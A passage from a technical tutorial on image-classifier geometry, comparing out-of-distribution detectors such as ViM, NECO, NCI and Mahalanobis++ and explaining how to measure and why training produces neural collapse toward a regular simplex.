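- **ViM:** log Σ exp(z_c) − α|Rh|, where Rh is the part of h outside the subspace in which the training features vary most, and α sets its weight.
- **NECO:** the largest logit times |Ph|/|h|, where Ph is the part of h inside such a subspace.
- **NCI:** |w_c| cos(w_c, h − μ) + α Σ|h_k|, where c is the predicted class and μ is the average training feature vector.
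- **fDBD:** the winner's average margin over all other classes, divided by |h − μ|.

Liu and Qin (2023) introduce NCI in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, where they argue that the features of familiar inputs gather around the predicted class's weight vector once μ is subtracted.

ViM and NECO can use information that the classifier ignores, because an unusually large component of h in the unseen subspace may indicate an unfamiliar input. But they derive their subspaces from the training features, and these subspaces needn't match the span of the decision vectors.

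Suppose the toy classifier has a third unit whose weights are all zero, and the training features all lie in the plane of the first two units and average zero. The table compares three feature vectors: a typical one, one with a large third component, and a short one.

| Score | Typical: (1, 1, 0) | Third component: (1, 1, 3) | Short: (0.2, 0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
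| Feature length | 1.41 | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| Largest cosine | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| ViM, with α = 1 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| NECO | 3 | 1.28 | 0.6 |
| NCI without its length term | 2.12 | 0.90 | 2.12 |

Feature length gives the highest score to the vector with a third component, although no training input had such a component. The two angle-based scores are lower for that vector but can't distinguish the short vector from the typical one. ViM and NECO give lower scores to both the short vector and the one with a third component because they combine a measure of how far h leaves the plane with the logits, which shrink as h gets shorter. If an unfamiliar image produces (1, 1, 0), all these detectors accept it.

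The largest cosine and the scores of ViM, NECO and NCI also depend on the arbitrary common shift of the class weight vectors. fDBD avoids this problem because it uses only decision vectors. It is also unaffected if we multiply all features by a constant and divide W by the same constant.

### How well the detectors work

Benchmarks often report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. A lower share is better. The table gives this share for networks trained on ImageNet. The first two columns of results average over the same five collections of unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein (2025) tested the 44 networks in *Mahalanobis++*.

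| Detector | One ResNet50 | Average of 44 networks | Average of 8 networks on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 57% | 53% | 78% |
| ViM | 43% | 42% | 77% |
| NECO | 47% | 46% | 78% |
| fDBD | 43% | 48% | 80% |
| NCI | 39% | – | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | – | 35% | 72% |

The last row is a detector that doesn't use the class weight vectors at all. Mahalanobis++ divides h by its length and then finds the smallest value over the classes of

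(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the class mean and Σ is the average covariance within the classes, both computed from training features of length 1. It had the lowest average in Müller and Hein's comparison. Knowing where the training data lie thus seems to help more than knowing where the class weight vectors point, which fits the earlier finding that the two can differ.

The newest comparison, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 detectors on near misses, using 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One, which ImageNet labels "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. On these images ViM and NECO were hardly better than the softmax probability, and fDBD was slightly worse. The best combination of network and detector still accepted 64% of the images.

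Results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the images are. With EVA02-L, one of the strongest networks in that study, ViM accepted 1.2% of a collection of plant photographs but 68% of the near misses. A good benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the inputs that a particular system will receive.

How the network was trained also matters. On the ResNet50 in the table, which is 76.7% accurate on ImageNet, NECO and fDBD both beat the softmax probability by at least ten points. Müller and Hein tested another ResNet50, with 80.9% accuracy, on the same five collections. For that network, the softmax probability accepted 72%, fDBD 75% and NECO 77%. The two networks have the same architecture, so their training probably explains the reversal.

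Liu and Qin also tested the parts of NCI separately. On the ResNet50 in the table, the sum of activations alone had an AUROC of 78.9%, below the 81.6% of softmax confidence. The cosine with the predicted class's weight vector, after subtracting μ, reached 83.3%. Multiplying it by |w_c| raised this to 84.4%, and adding the sum of activations raised it to 88.6%. Adding the ordinary length |h| instead gave only about a third of that last gain. The useful quantity therefore differs somewhat from geometric length. For a given |h|, the sum of activations is larger when the activity is spread over many units, and unlike |h|, it changes if we rotate the axes.

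On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the length term added nothing. On a Swin v2 transformer, NCI was the best detector in the comparison but still accepted 66% of unfamiliar images. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) later measured an average AUROC of 85.0% for NCI across three ImageNet networks, and warns that a detector's gains on one architecture don't consistently carry over to others.

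Better formulas can't remove all these errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors of this kind test whether an input leads to unusual features or an unconfident prediction, rather than whether the input itself is unfamiliar. An image of an unknown fish can have features that are ordinary for a fish, while an unusual photograph of a known class can have strange features.

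### When a short feature vector signals an unfamiliar input

The argument for using length is that longer feature vectors in the correct class's cone reduce the loss, so training lengthens the feature vectors of familiar inputs. New inputs get long feature vectors only if they activate the same units. *DAVIS* (2026) describes strong activations for familiar inputs and weaker, more uniform ones for unfamiliar inputs. But *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), which proposes a length-based detector, acknowledges that unrecognisable or deliberately manipulated images can also activate a network's filters.

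Another reason, from Liu and Qin, is that the class means move towards a regular simplex and need enough length to form one. This seems weaker, since a regular simplex can have any size and the pressure towards greater length comes from the loss.

Soft labels remove much of that pressure. With 1,000 classes and a label smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and making h longer beyond that point raises the loss. Training then no longer favors especially long feature vectors for familiar inputs. Some losses remove the effect of length entirely (see "Training a classifier so that its angles carry meaning").

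Classes can also differ in the typical length of their feature vectors. Müller and Hein found that lengths varied strongly both between and within classes in a SwinV2 network, but much less in a vision transformer trained with a different recipe. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs do not always have shorter features. Where typical lengths differ strongly between classes, a single threshold on length would reject many familiar images from classes with short features.

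In the SwinV2 network, short features caused the opposite error in the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, which uses the formula above without first dividing h by its length. The detector gave short feature vectors small distances whether or not the input was familiar, so it accepted many unfamiliar inputs. Lengthening the features of unfamiliar images made the images easier to detect, and shortening the features made them harder to detect. Plain black or single-colour images often escaped detection because they produce little activity in the network and therefore have short features.

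Dividing by the length greatly reduced this problem. On NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar images checked by hand, the share the detector wrongly accepted fell from 58% to 31%. The detector also passed all 17 tests with simple artificial images, 10 of which it had failed before. The same step did not help in the vision transformer, whose lengths were already regular.

How best to treat length can also depend on the task. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a number α to control how strongly it suppresses the length of h. The best value was about 1 on CIFAR-10, where direction was often enough, and about 0.2 on ImageNet, where length added useful information. This agrees with Liu and Qin's finding that length helped on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

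Even within one network, how well feature length detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the kind of input. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), feature length detected one group of ink marks with an AUROC of 82% and another with only 56%, while ViM scored 66% on both.

Plotting the length of h separately for each class on held-out inputs, next to the lengths for unfamiliar inputs the system is likely to meet, can help show whether length is a useful warning sign. If the lengths differ as much between classes as between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, comparing the length of h with the typical length for its predicted class is safer than using one threshold for all classes. If familiar and unfamiliar lengths still overlap after that comparison, the detector should divide by the length or leave it out.

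## Measuring whether the classes form a regular simplex

Three vectors in a plane are spread as widely as possible when each pair is 120° apart. In ordinary space, four vectors are when they point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. In general, K vectors form a regular simplex, or simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF), when they have equal length and the angle between every pair is the same and as large as possible.

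Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) reported in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* that image classifiers approach this arrangement if trained for long enough, a process they named neural collapse. With many classes, even random vectors look much like a regular simplex, so the claim is easy to overstate.

If K vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c can't be lower than −1/(K − 1), and at that value the vectors add up to zero. The expected angle between any two vectors is therefore 120° for 3 classes, 96.4° for 10, 90.6° for 100 and 90.06° for 1,000. The arrangement needs K − 1 dimensions, so ImageNet's thousand classes can form it in ResNet50 but not in Swin-T, which has only 768 units.

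### The 2020 study

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. Every class had the same number of training images, and the researchers did not augment the data with random crops, flips or similar changes. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. It continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, a stretch the researchers call the terminal phase. They define its start as the point when training accuracy reaches 99.6% on ImageNet and 99.9% on the other datasets, rather than 100%, because some of the labels are wrong.

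For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and family, they took the learning rate with the best final test accuracy and tracked four properties:

1. NC1: the feature vectors of each class shrink to their class mean.
2. NC2: the class means, after centring, become equally long and equally spaced, like a regular simplex.
3. NC3: the class weight vectors align with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
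4. NC4: the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to h.

The measures of all four fell towards zero during training, and NC1 kept falling well into the terminal phase. Over that phase, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, and the median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet.

These networks differ from those people usually deploy. The ImageNet ResNet had 152 layers but ended with a test accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 76.7% and 80.9% for the two ResNet50s in the previous section. The study is good evidence about networks that fit balanced training data almost perfectly, but weaker evidence about networks whose training stops earlier.

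### Computing the four measures

The preparation is the same for all four:

1. Run the training inputs through the network with augmentation switched off, and record h exactly as the final layer receives it. Do the same for held-out inputs, and keep the two sets apart.
2. Average h within each class to get the class mean μ_c. Average the K class means to get μ_G, and subtract it: m_c = μ_c − μ_G. Averaging over classes instead of inputs stops large classes from pulling the origin towards themselves.
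3. Centre the class weight vectors and the biases.
4. For the within-class covariance Σ_W, subtract from each h its own class mean, multiply the result by its transpose, and average over all inputs, giving each class equal weight. For the between-class covariance Σ_B, do the same with the vectors m_c and average over classes.

Papyan and colleagues centred the class means but not the weights. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) centres both, which is safer because centring the weights removes the arbitrary shift they share.

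**NC1** compares the two covariances:

trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K.

The class means span at most K − 1 dimensions, so Σ_B usually has no inverse, and the pseudoinverse Σ_B⁺ inverts it only within that span. Variation within a class therefore doesn't count if it is perpendicular to all the m_c, and it counts heavily in directions where the class means barely differ. As a result, the measure can depend on the threshold below which the software treats eigenvalues as zero. Averaging |M⁺(h − μ_c)|² over the inputs, where M is the matrix whose columns are the m_c, is an equivalent calculation that avoids large matrices.

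**NC2** has two parts, equal lengths and equal angles. Papyan and colleagues measure the first by dividing the standard deviation of the lengths |m_c| by their average. For the second, they compute the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes, and the average distance of those cosines from −1/(K − 1). They do the same for the class weight vectors.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) combines lengths and angles into one number. Let G be the K × K table of dot products between the vectors, and ‖G‖ the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measure is the distance between G/‖G‖ and the same table for a regular simplex. For centred vectors it simplifies to

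simplex distance = √(2 − 2 trace(G) / (√(K − 1) ‖G‖)).

The toy classifier's centred weights are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Their Gram matrix G has a trace of 10 and ‖G‖ = 8.72, so their simplex distance is 0.61. The highest possible value for three classes is 0.77, which occurs when all the vectors lie on one line.

**NC3** measures the distance between the weights and the class means after scaling each set to the same total length:

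alignment distance = √(2 − 2r), with r = Σ w_c·m_c / √(Σ|w_c|² × Σ|m_c|²).

It is 0 for perfect alignment and about 1.41 when the two sets are unrelated. Papyan and colleagues plot its square.

**NC4** is the share of inputs for which the network's choice differs from the class with the nearest training mean. Papyan and colleagues compute it on test images, which is more demanding than using training images, where two classifiers that are both nearly always right must agree on nearly all inputs. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) instead describes NC4 as the share of inputs that the nearest-mean rule gets wrong. The two versions are almost the same for a network that makes no mistakes, but they can differ widely on test data.

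### Why the fourth property follows from the others

The squared distance from h to a class mean is

|h − μ_c|² = |h − μ_G|² − 2 m_c·(h − μ_G) + |m_c|².

The first term is the same for every class. If all the m_c have the same length, the last term is too, and the nearest mean belongs to the class with the largest m_c·(h − μ_G). Suppose further that each w_c is the same positive multiple of m_c and that the biases cancel the offset μ_G. Then, for any h, the logits rank the classes by how close their means are to h, nearest first.

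*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* checks the condition on the biases by computing the length of b + Wμ_G, which should be zero. If the weights and biases are centred, adding the same constant to all the logits does not affect this check.

Papyan and colleagues also prove that complete NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 if the final layer has either the lowest squared error or the largest margins possible for those features. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the largest-margin layer when the features are fixed. The converse does not hold, because a network's predictions can match the nearest-mean rule even when its classes are not evenly spaced.

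### What random vectors would score

The cosines between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have a spread of about 0.022, which corresponds to 1.3° either side of a right angle. In a regular simplex of 1,000 classes, the angle between every pair of vectors is 90.06°. Most pairs of random vectors are therefore within a degree or so of the simplex angle. If the vectors' entries follow a bell curve, their lengths also vary by only about 1.6%. Near-equal lengths and angles among 1,000 classes are therefore weak evidence that training arranged them.

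The average cosine is even weaker evidence, and only the spread of the cosines is informative. Centred vectors sum to zero, so if their lengths are equal, their average cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1) however unevenly they are spaced.

For K random vectors in d dimensions, the simplex distance is about √(2 − 2√(d/(d + K))). The table gives this baseline for d = 2,048.

| Classes | Angle in a regular simplex | Simplex distance of random vectors | Highest possible simplex distance |
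|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 96.4° | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 90.6° | 0.22 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 90.06° | 0.60 | 1.39 |

With 1,000 classes, the simplex distance separates random vectors from a true simplex much better than the average error in the cosines does. The average error is only about 0.018 for random vectors, but the simplex distance adds up nearly half a million such errors. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.10 for single pairs, which is the largest cosine expected among the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 random vectors.

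Random vectors approximate NC3 poorly, though, because high dimensionality does not align weights with class means. An alignment distance well below 1.41 is therefore evidence of training, even with 1,000 classes.

### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

The measures never reach zero in practice, and researchers have not agreed on a value at which a network counts as collapsed. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, therefore compare each measure with its value before training. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, report both values for networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the random baseline for the same number of classes and dimensions.

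| Dataset | NC1, untrained | NC1, trained | Simplex distance, untrained | Simplex distance, trained | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Training spread the class means much farther apart than they were in the untrained network. On CIFAR-10, they started close to a single line, where the simplex distance would be 1.15. But the trained means are still less regular than random vectors would be, so these numbers don't support the claim that training arranges the classes more evenly than chance would.

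NC1 fell far more, and random class means could not explain the drop. NC4 also fell, from roughly 0.9 to below 0.001. With ten classes, one would expect a disagreement of about 0.9 by chance.

A third baseline is a network trained on random labels. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, and networks that were wide enough memorised the labels and still collapsed. Good scores on training data therefore don't show that the images in a class share visible features, or that the network will recognise new examples.

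Retraining a large model on random labels takes a lot of compute. A check that takes less is to keep the trained network and shuffle the labels only when computing the class means. This gives the values of NC1 and NC2 for groups of inputs that have no real difference between them.

### Held-out data and ordinary training lengths

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse occurs reliably on training sets in many settings, but not on test sets. It also found cases where more collapse on the training set coincided with worse test performance.

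Networks may not collapse in the time that people normally train them. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured NC1 while fine-tuning ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT-Base on CivilComments and MultiNLI. NC1 dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. They saw no strong sign of collapse within the usual number of steps, or after more than three times as many. The NC1 values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

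This is useful evidence against assuming collapse in an ordinary fine-tuned network, but the measurement may not describe h. Hill and colleagues report 100,352 features for ResNet50, which is 49 × 2,048. That matches the activations at all 49 positions of the last grid, before the network averages them into h. For BERT-Base, the feature counts are likewise multiples of its 768 units, at 128 and 220 times that number. The within-class variation then includes differences between positions that averaging would remove. The larger vectors also explain why they needed to approximate NC1. Computing it exactly from its two covariance matrices would have taken 150 GiB of memory for ResNet50, while the matrices for the 2,048 numbers in h take less than 0.1 GiB.

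Three of the four datasets have only two classes, whose centred vectors are always exact opposites, so measuring NC2 would have been uninformative for those datasets. Evidence on models with many more classes comes mostly from language models (see "Applying the reading to language models").

### Good scores on some measures and bad ones on others

The two-class example in "Comparing a class weight vector with the direction of the class's data" shows how much the measures can differ. Its simplex distance is 0, as it must be with two classes, but its NC1 is 2. The 45° angle between weights and class means gives an alignment distance of 0.77. The nearest-mean rule uses only unit 1, so it disagrees with the classifier on 31% of inputs.

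Trained networks show similar splits. Zhao and colleagues trained small image networks almost 3,900 times with different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the simplest optimiser. AdamW is a variant of Adam, and SignumW uses only the signs of the averaged gradients. The first two rows of the table come from one comparison on Fashion-MNIST, and the third row is the AdamW run with the best NC3. The percentages are changes from the untrained network.

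| Optimiser | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 (−99%) | 0.29 (−63%) | 0.35 (−75%) |
| SignumW | 0.30 (−96%) | 1.15 (+44%) | 1.40 (−1%) |
| AdamW, best run | 0.01 (more than −99%) | 0.14 (−82%) | 0.49 (−65%) |

With SignumW, NC1 fell by 96%, which on its own could be mistaken for collapse. But if NC2 is the simplex distance defined above, the class means ended up almost on a single line. The weights were no better aligned with the class means than at the start. Zhao and colleagues also found that NC4 is satisfied whenever training accuracy approaches 100%, regardless of the other measures, so a low NC4 on training data adds little information beyond the training accuracy.

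The AdamW run has the lowest NC2 of the four optimisers compared this way, but a poor NC3. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. They trace it to the sum of the class weight vectors, which should be zero in a regular simplex but grew during training with AdamW. Softmax ignores this common component, but their definition of NC3 includes it. Even if the centred weights matched the class means perfectly, a common component with 23% of the squared length of W would produce an alignment distance of 0.49. Part of AdamW's poor NC3 may therefore have no effect on any prediction, and recomputing NC3 with centred weights would show how much. "Why training produces a regular simplex, and when it does not" explains why the optimiser matters.

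The same component can also make a score look too good. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, use the standard deviation of the cosines between raw class weight vectors as a proxy for the whole geometry. For the toy's centred weights, this standard deviation is 0.37. Adding a third unit with a weight of 10 for every class changes no probability but lowers the score to 0.02, because all three vectors now point in nearly the same direction. Liu and colleagues use the score only to pick a varied set of saved networks from a training run, so their method doesn't require it to be a good test of collapse.

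A common substitute for NC1 is also available, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) uses this ratio, computed on 5% of the training data. It is quick enough to compute for every layer after every epoch. The ratio counts variation in all directions, so it is 8 in the two-class example, where NC1 is 2. Alqithami (2026) points out in *CÆNL* that such a ratio can't be used to verify the angles, the alignment of the weights or agreement with the nearest-mean rule.

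A network that does well on all four measures can still represent its classes unevenly in other respects. In the collapsed networks that Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained, on average between 24% and 56% of the last layer's units output zero for every training image of a given class. Most of those units were active for some other class. The correlation patterns among the units also differed much more between some pairs of classes than between others.

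Keeping the measures separate can have practical value. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used eight measures of NC1 to NC3 to predict which detectors of unfamiliar inputs would suit a given network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks without giving it any unfamiliar images. The predictor produced a shortlist of detectors, and the average gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. Someone who has to pick just one detector would probably gain less, because the shortlist was scored by its best member.

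## Why training produces a regular simplex, and when it does not

A regular simplex is the best arrangement of a network's vectors only when their length is limited or penalised, as it is under weight decay. With cross-entropy alone, once the network ranks the correct class first for every training example, making the vectors longer can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the angles between them.

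### The best logits of a given length

Take one example of class c and fix the length ρ of its centred logits. Beggas derives the logits that give the lowest loss. Centred logits add up to zero, so those of the wrong classes add up to −z_c. The loss depends on the sum of exp(z_j − z_c) over the wrong classes. By Jensen's inequality, a sum of exponentials with a given average exponent is smallest when all the exponents are equal. For a given z_c, then, every wrong class should have the same logit, −z_c/(K − 1), and the loss becomes

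log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−K z_c/(K − 1))).

This falls as z_c rises, so z_c should be as large as the fixed length allows. Because the logits are centred, z_c equals their dot product with the vector that has 1 − 1/K in position c and −1/K everywhere else. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so z_c is at most ρ√((K − 1)/K). It reaches that value only if the logits point along this vector. The vector's entries for the wrong classes are all equal, which is also the condition for equality in Jensen's inequality. Each class therefore has exactly one best direction, the same for every ρ. The cosine between any two of these K directions is −1/(K − 1), so they form a regular simplex.

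In the toy classifier, h = (1, 1) gives the centred logits (2, 1, −3), with length 3.74 and a loss of 0.32 if class 1 is correct. The logits of that length with the lowest loss are (3.06, −1.53, −1.53), which give a loss of 0.02. Much of the length of the toy's logits comes from putting class 3 far below class 2, which hardly reduces the loss.

Beggas also shows that if one example per class shares a budget of total squared length, the total loss is lowest when every example gets an equal part. Without a budget, other arrangements can also drive the loss to zero. Suppose three examples, one from each class, have the logits

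t(2, 0, −2), t(−2, 2, 0) and t(−2, 0, 2).

The correct class leads by at least 2t in each case, so the loss tends to zero as t grows. But the cosines between the three sets of logits stay at −1/2, −1 and +1/2. These logits must be √3 times as long as those of a regular simplex to reach the same smallest lead, which doesn't matter if their length is unrestricted.

### Splitting the logits between features and weights

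Simplex logits do not guarantee simplex features, because many pairs of features and weights have the same dot products. Suppose each class has one feature vector h_c and every correct class leads every wrong one by a. In an example from Beggas with three classes in two dimensions, we start with features and weights that both form a regular simplex. We then multiply the first entry of every feature vector by t and the second by 1/t, and do the reverse to the weights. With t = 2 and a = 1, this gives:

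| | Regular simplex | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Angles between feature vectors | 120°, 120°, 120° | 164°, 98°, 98° |
| Angles between class weight vectors | 120°, 120°, 120° | 47°, 157°, 157° |
| Lead of the correct class | 1 | 1 |
| Total squared length of all vectors | 4 | 8.5 |

The simplex is the cheapest option by total squared length. Expanding the squares shows why:

Σ|h_c|² + Σ|w_c|² = 2 Σ w_c·h_c + Σ|h_c − w_c|².

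The products w_c·h_c are the correct classes' logits, and their sum is fixed at a(K − 1), so the total is smallest when h_c = w_c for every class. The dot products between class weight vectors then equal the logits, so the weights form a regular simplex too. This accounts for NC2 (equal spacing) and NC3 (alignment).

NC1, the shrinking of each class to its mean, follows from the convexity of cross-entropy. *On the Emergence of Simplex Symmetry in the Final and Penultimate Layers* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) proves that replacing the logits of each example with the average logits of its class never raises the loss. For example, suppose there are two classes, and the correct logit leads the other by 1 on one input and by 3 on another input of the same class. Replacing both leads with their average, 2, lowers the average loss from 0.18 to 0.13.

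### Treating the features as free variables

These arguments assume that feature vectors can be chosen directly, but a real network computes them from its inputs. Theorists address this difference with a free-feature model, also called an unconstrained-features or layer-peeled model, which omits the earlier layers and lets training adjust each training example's feature vector independently. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any features for its training examples.

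*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* studies this objective:

average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)|W|² + (λ_H/2)|H|² + (λ_b/2)|b|²,

where H contains all the feature vectors and |W|² and |H|² are sums of squared entries. If every class has n examples and d is at least K, the theorem states that at every global minimum the class weight vectors form a regular simplex, the biases are all equal, and each feature vector of class c is exactly √(λ_W/(λ_H n)) w_c. The simplex can still have any orientation, and if the penalties are too strong, it shrinks to a single point at the origin.

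The penalties also determine its size. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derive a formula for the logits, which implies that every training example gives its correct class a probability of

1 − (K − 1)λ√n, with λ = √(λ_W λ_H).

For ten classes with 5,000 images each and λ = 0.00003, this is 98%. All the vectors shrink to zero if λ√n is 1/K or more.

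A global minimum matters only if training can find it. When d is greater than K, every zero-gradient point that isn't a global minimum has a direction in which the objective curves downwards, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely doesn't get stuck there. In experiments with ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, SGD, Adam and L-BFGS (which also estimates curvature) all produced collapse.

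AdamW produced only partial collapse in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns minima of the penalised loss and AdamW does not minimise that loss. Classic Adam can include weight decay in the gradient, which keeps the penalty part of the objective. AdamW instead shrinks the weights in a separate step that bypasses Adam's rescaling, so it can settle elsewhere. Adam and sign-based optimisers also treat each coordinate separately, so their updates depend on the choice of axes, whereas total squared length stays the same if we rotate the axes. E and Wojtowytsch asked in 2020 whether collapse would occur with such optimisers.

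The free-feature model can also fail because the earlier layers are too limited. E and Wojtowytsch show that networks with a single hidden layer generally don't give all inputs in a class the same output, even after long training by gradient descent. In one example, three inputs lie on a line, and the middle one is in a different class from the outer two. The hidden layer can't set its outputs for the three inputs independently, which the free-feature model requires.

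Another gap is that ordinary weight decay penalises the weights of every layer, not the features. Small weights keep the features short when the inputs are bounded, but in deep networks, penalising the weights can favour a different arrangement from penalising the features.

### Growth without weight decay

Networks can also approach a simplex without weight decay. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) analyses free features trained with no penalty, by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. The vectors grow without bound, so only their directions can converge.

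Late in training, the examples with the smallest logit leads contribute nearly all the loss. At a given total squared length, the loss is then lowest for the arrangement that makes the smallest lead as large as possible. This is a maximum-margin solution, where "margin" means the logit lead, not the distance to a boundary. Ji and colleagues prove that

smallest lead ≤ (|W|² + |H|²) / (2(K − 1)√n),

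with equality only for a collapsed arrangement in which |W| = |H|.

They also prove that once the summed loss falls below log 2, which requires every example to be classified correctly, the directions approach a solution of the first-order conditions for this maximum-margin problem. Some of those solutions are not simplexes. In one example, four classes have the weight vectors (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1), and each class has a single feature vector equal to its weight vector. The four vectors form a square with a smallest lead of 2, while a simplex of the same total squared length has a lead of 2.67. The gradient points along the vectors, so training from this start lengthens them without turning them.

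However, a slight turn in the right direction lowers the loss, and Ji and colleagues prove that such a turn exists for every arrangement that isn't collapsed. Small random disturbances should therefore be enough to move training away from the square. When Ji and colleagues trained ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the measures of collapse kept falling throughout training.

Convergence is extremely slow. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports that the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time, so halving the distance requires squaring the training time. This may be one reason networks trained for ordinary lengths of time still look far from collapsed.

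### Rare classes can merge

The theorems above assume that every class has the same number of training examples. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption, predicted that rare classes can become indistinguishable, and confirmed this in experiments. The paper calls the effect minority collapse.

Hong and Ling found the exact threshold for a dataset with two groups of classes, common ones with n_A examples each and rare ones with n_B. Suppose the network gives two rare classes identical logits. Separating them slightly reduces the average loss in proportion to n_B/N, where N is the total number of examples. It also adds squared length to the features and weights, and the penalty for this grows in proportion to λ√n_B. Separation is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the penalty, so the rare classes merge when

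λ > √n_B / N.

They tested this with ResNet18 on a reduced CIFAR-10, applying the penalties directly to the last layer's weights and features. With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, the formula predicts that the rare classes merge at λ = 0.0033, and they did. With λ fixed at 0.005 and 100 images in each rare class, the rare classes merged once the common classes had about 300 images each. So adding images of common classes can merge the rare ones, because it reduces the rare classes' share of the average loss.

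The theory less accurately predicted the stronger penalty at which all ten classes merge. It predicted a threshold of 0.0075 for the first dataset, but the network's outputs were already constant at 0.0069.

These penalties are strong. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.00003 and 50,000 images, a class would merge with other equally rare classes only if it had two images or fewer. Complete merging should therefore be uncommon under penalties this weak, but unequal class sizes still distort the angles. Hong and Ling prove that the features of each class still shrink to a point, while the angle between two classes depends on how many examples each has. They saw this pattern in all 12 combinations of three networks, two datasets and two degrees of imbalance.

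More data restores the simplex only slowly. If the ratio of class sizes and the product Nλ stay fixed, the deviation from a simplex shrinks in proportion to 1/log N. Oversampling the rare classes is a more direct remedy, and the threshold can be used to estimate how much is needed to prevent merging.

### More classes than d + 1

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, study what replaces the regular simplex when a network has too many classes to form one. They assume that all feature vectors and class weight vectors have length 1 and that there are no biases. They also divide the logits by a temperature, so lowering the temperature has the same effect as lengthening the vectors.

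As the temperature approaches zero, the best class weight vectors form a softmax code, the arrangement that maximizes the smallest distance from any vector to the nearest weighted average of the others. For K ≤ d + 1, this is the regular simplex, with a distance of K/(K − 1). In two dimensions it is a regular polygon, and the distance shrinks quickly as classes are added. With ten classes it is 0.19, compared with 1.11 for a simplex.

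The orthoplex regime lies between those cases, where K is between d + 2 and 2d. It is named after the figure formed by d perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors. Alcala and colleagues prove that the softmax codes here are exactly the arrangements in which all vectors are at least 90° apart, and that the best feature vectors equal the class weight vectors. The distance that softmax codes maximize is 1 in this regime.

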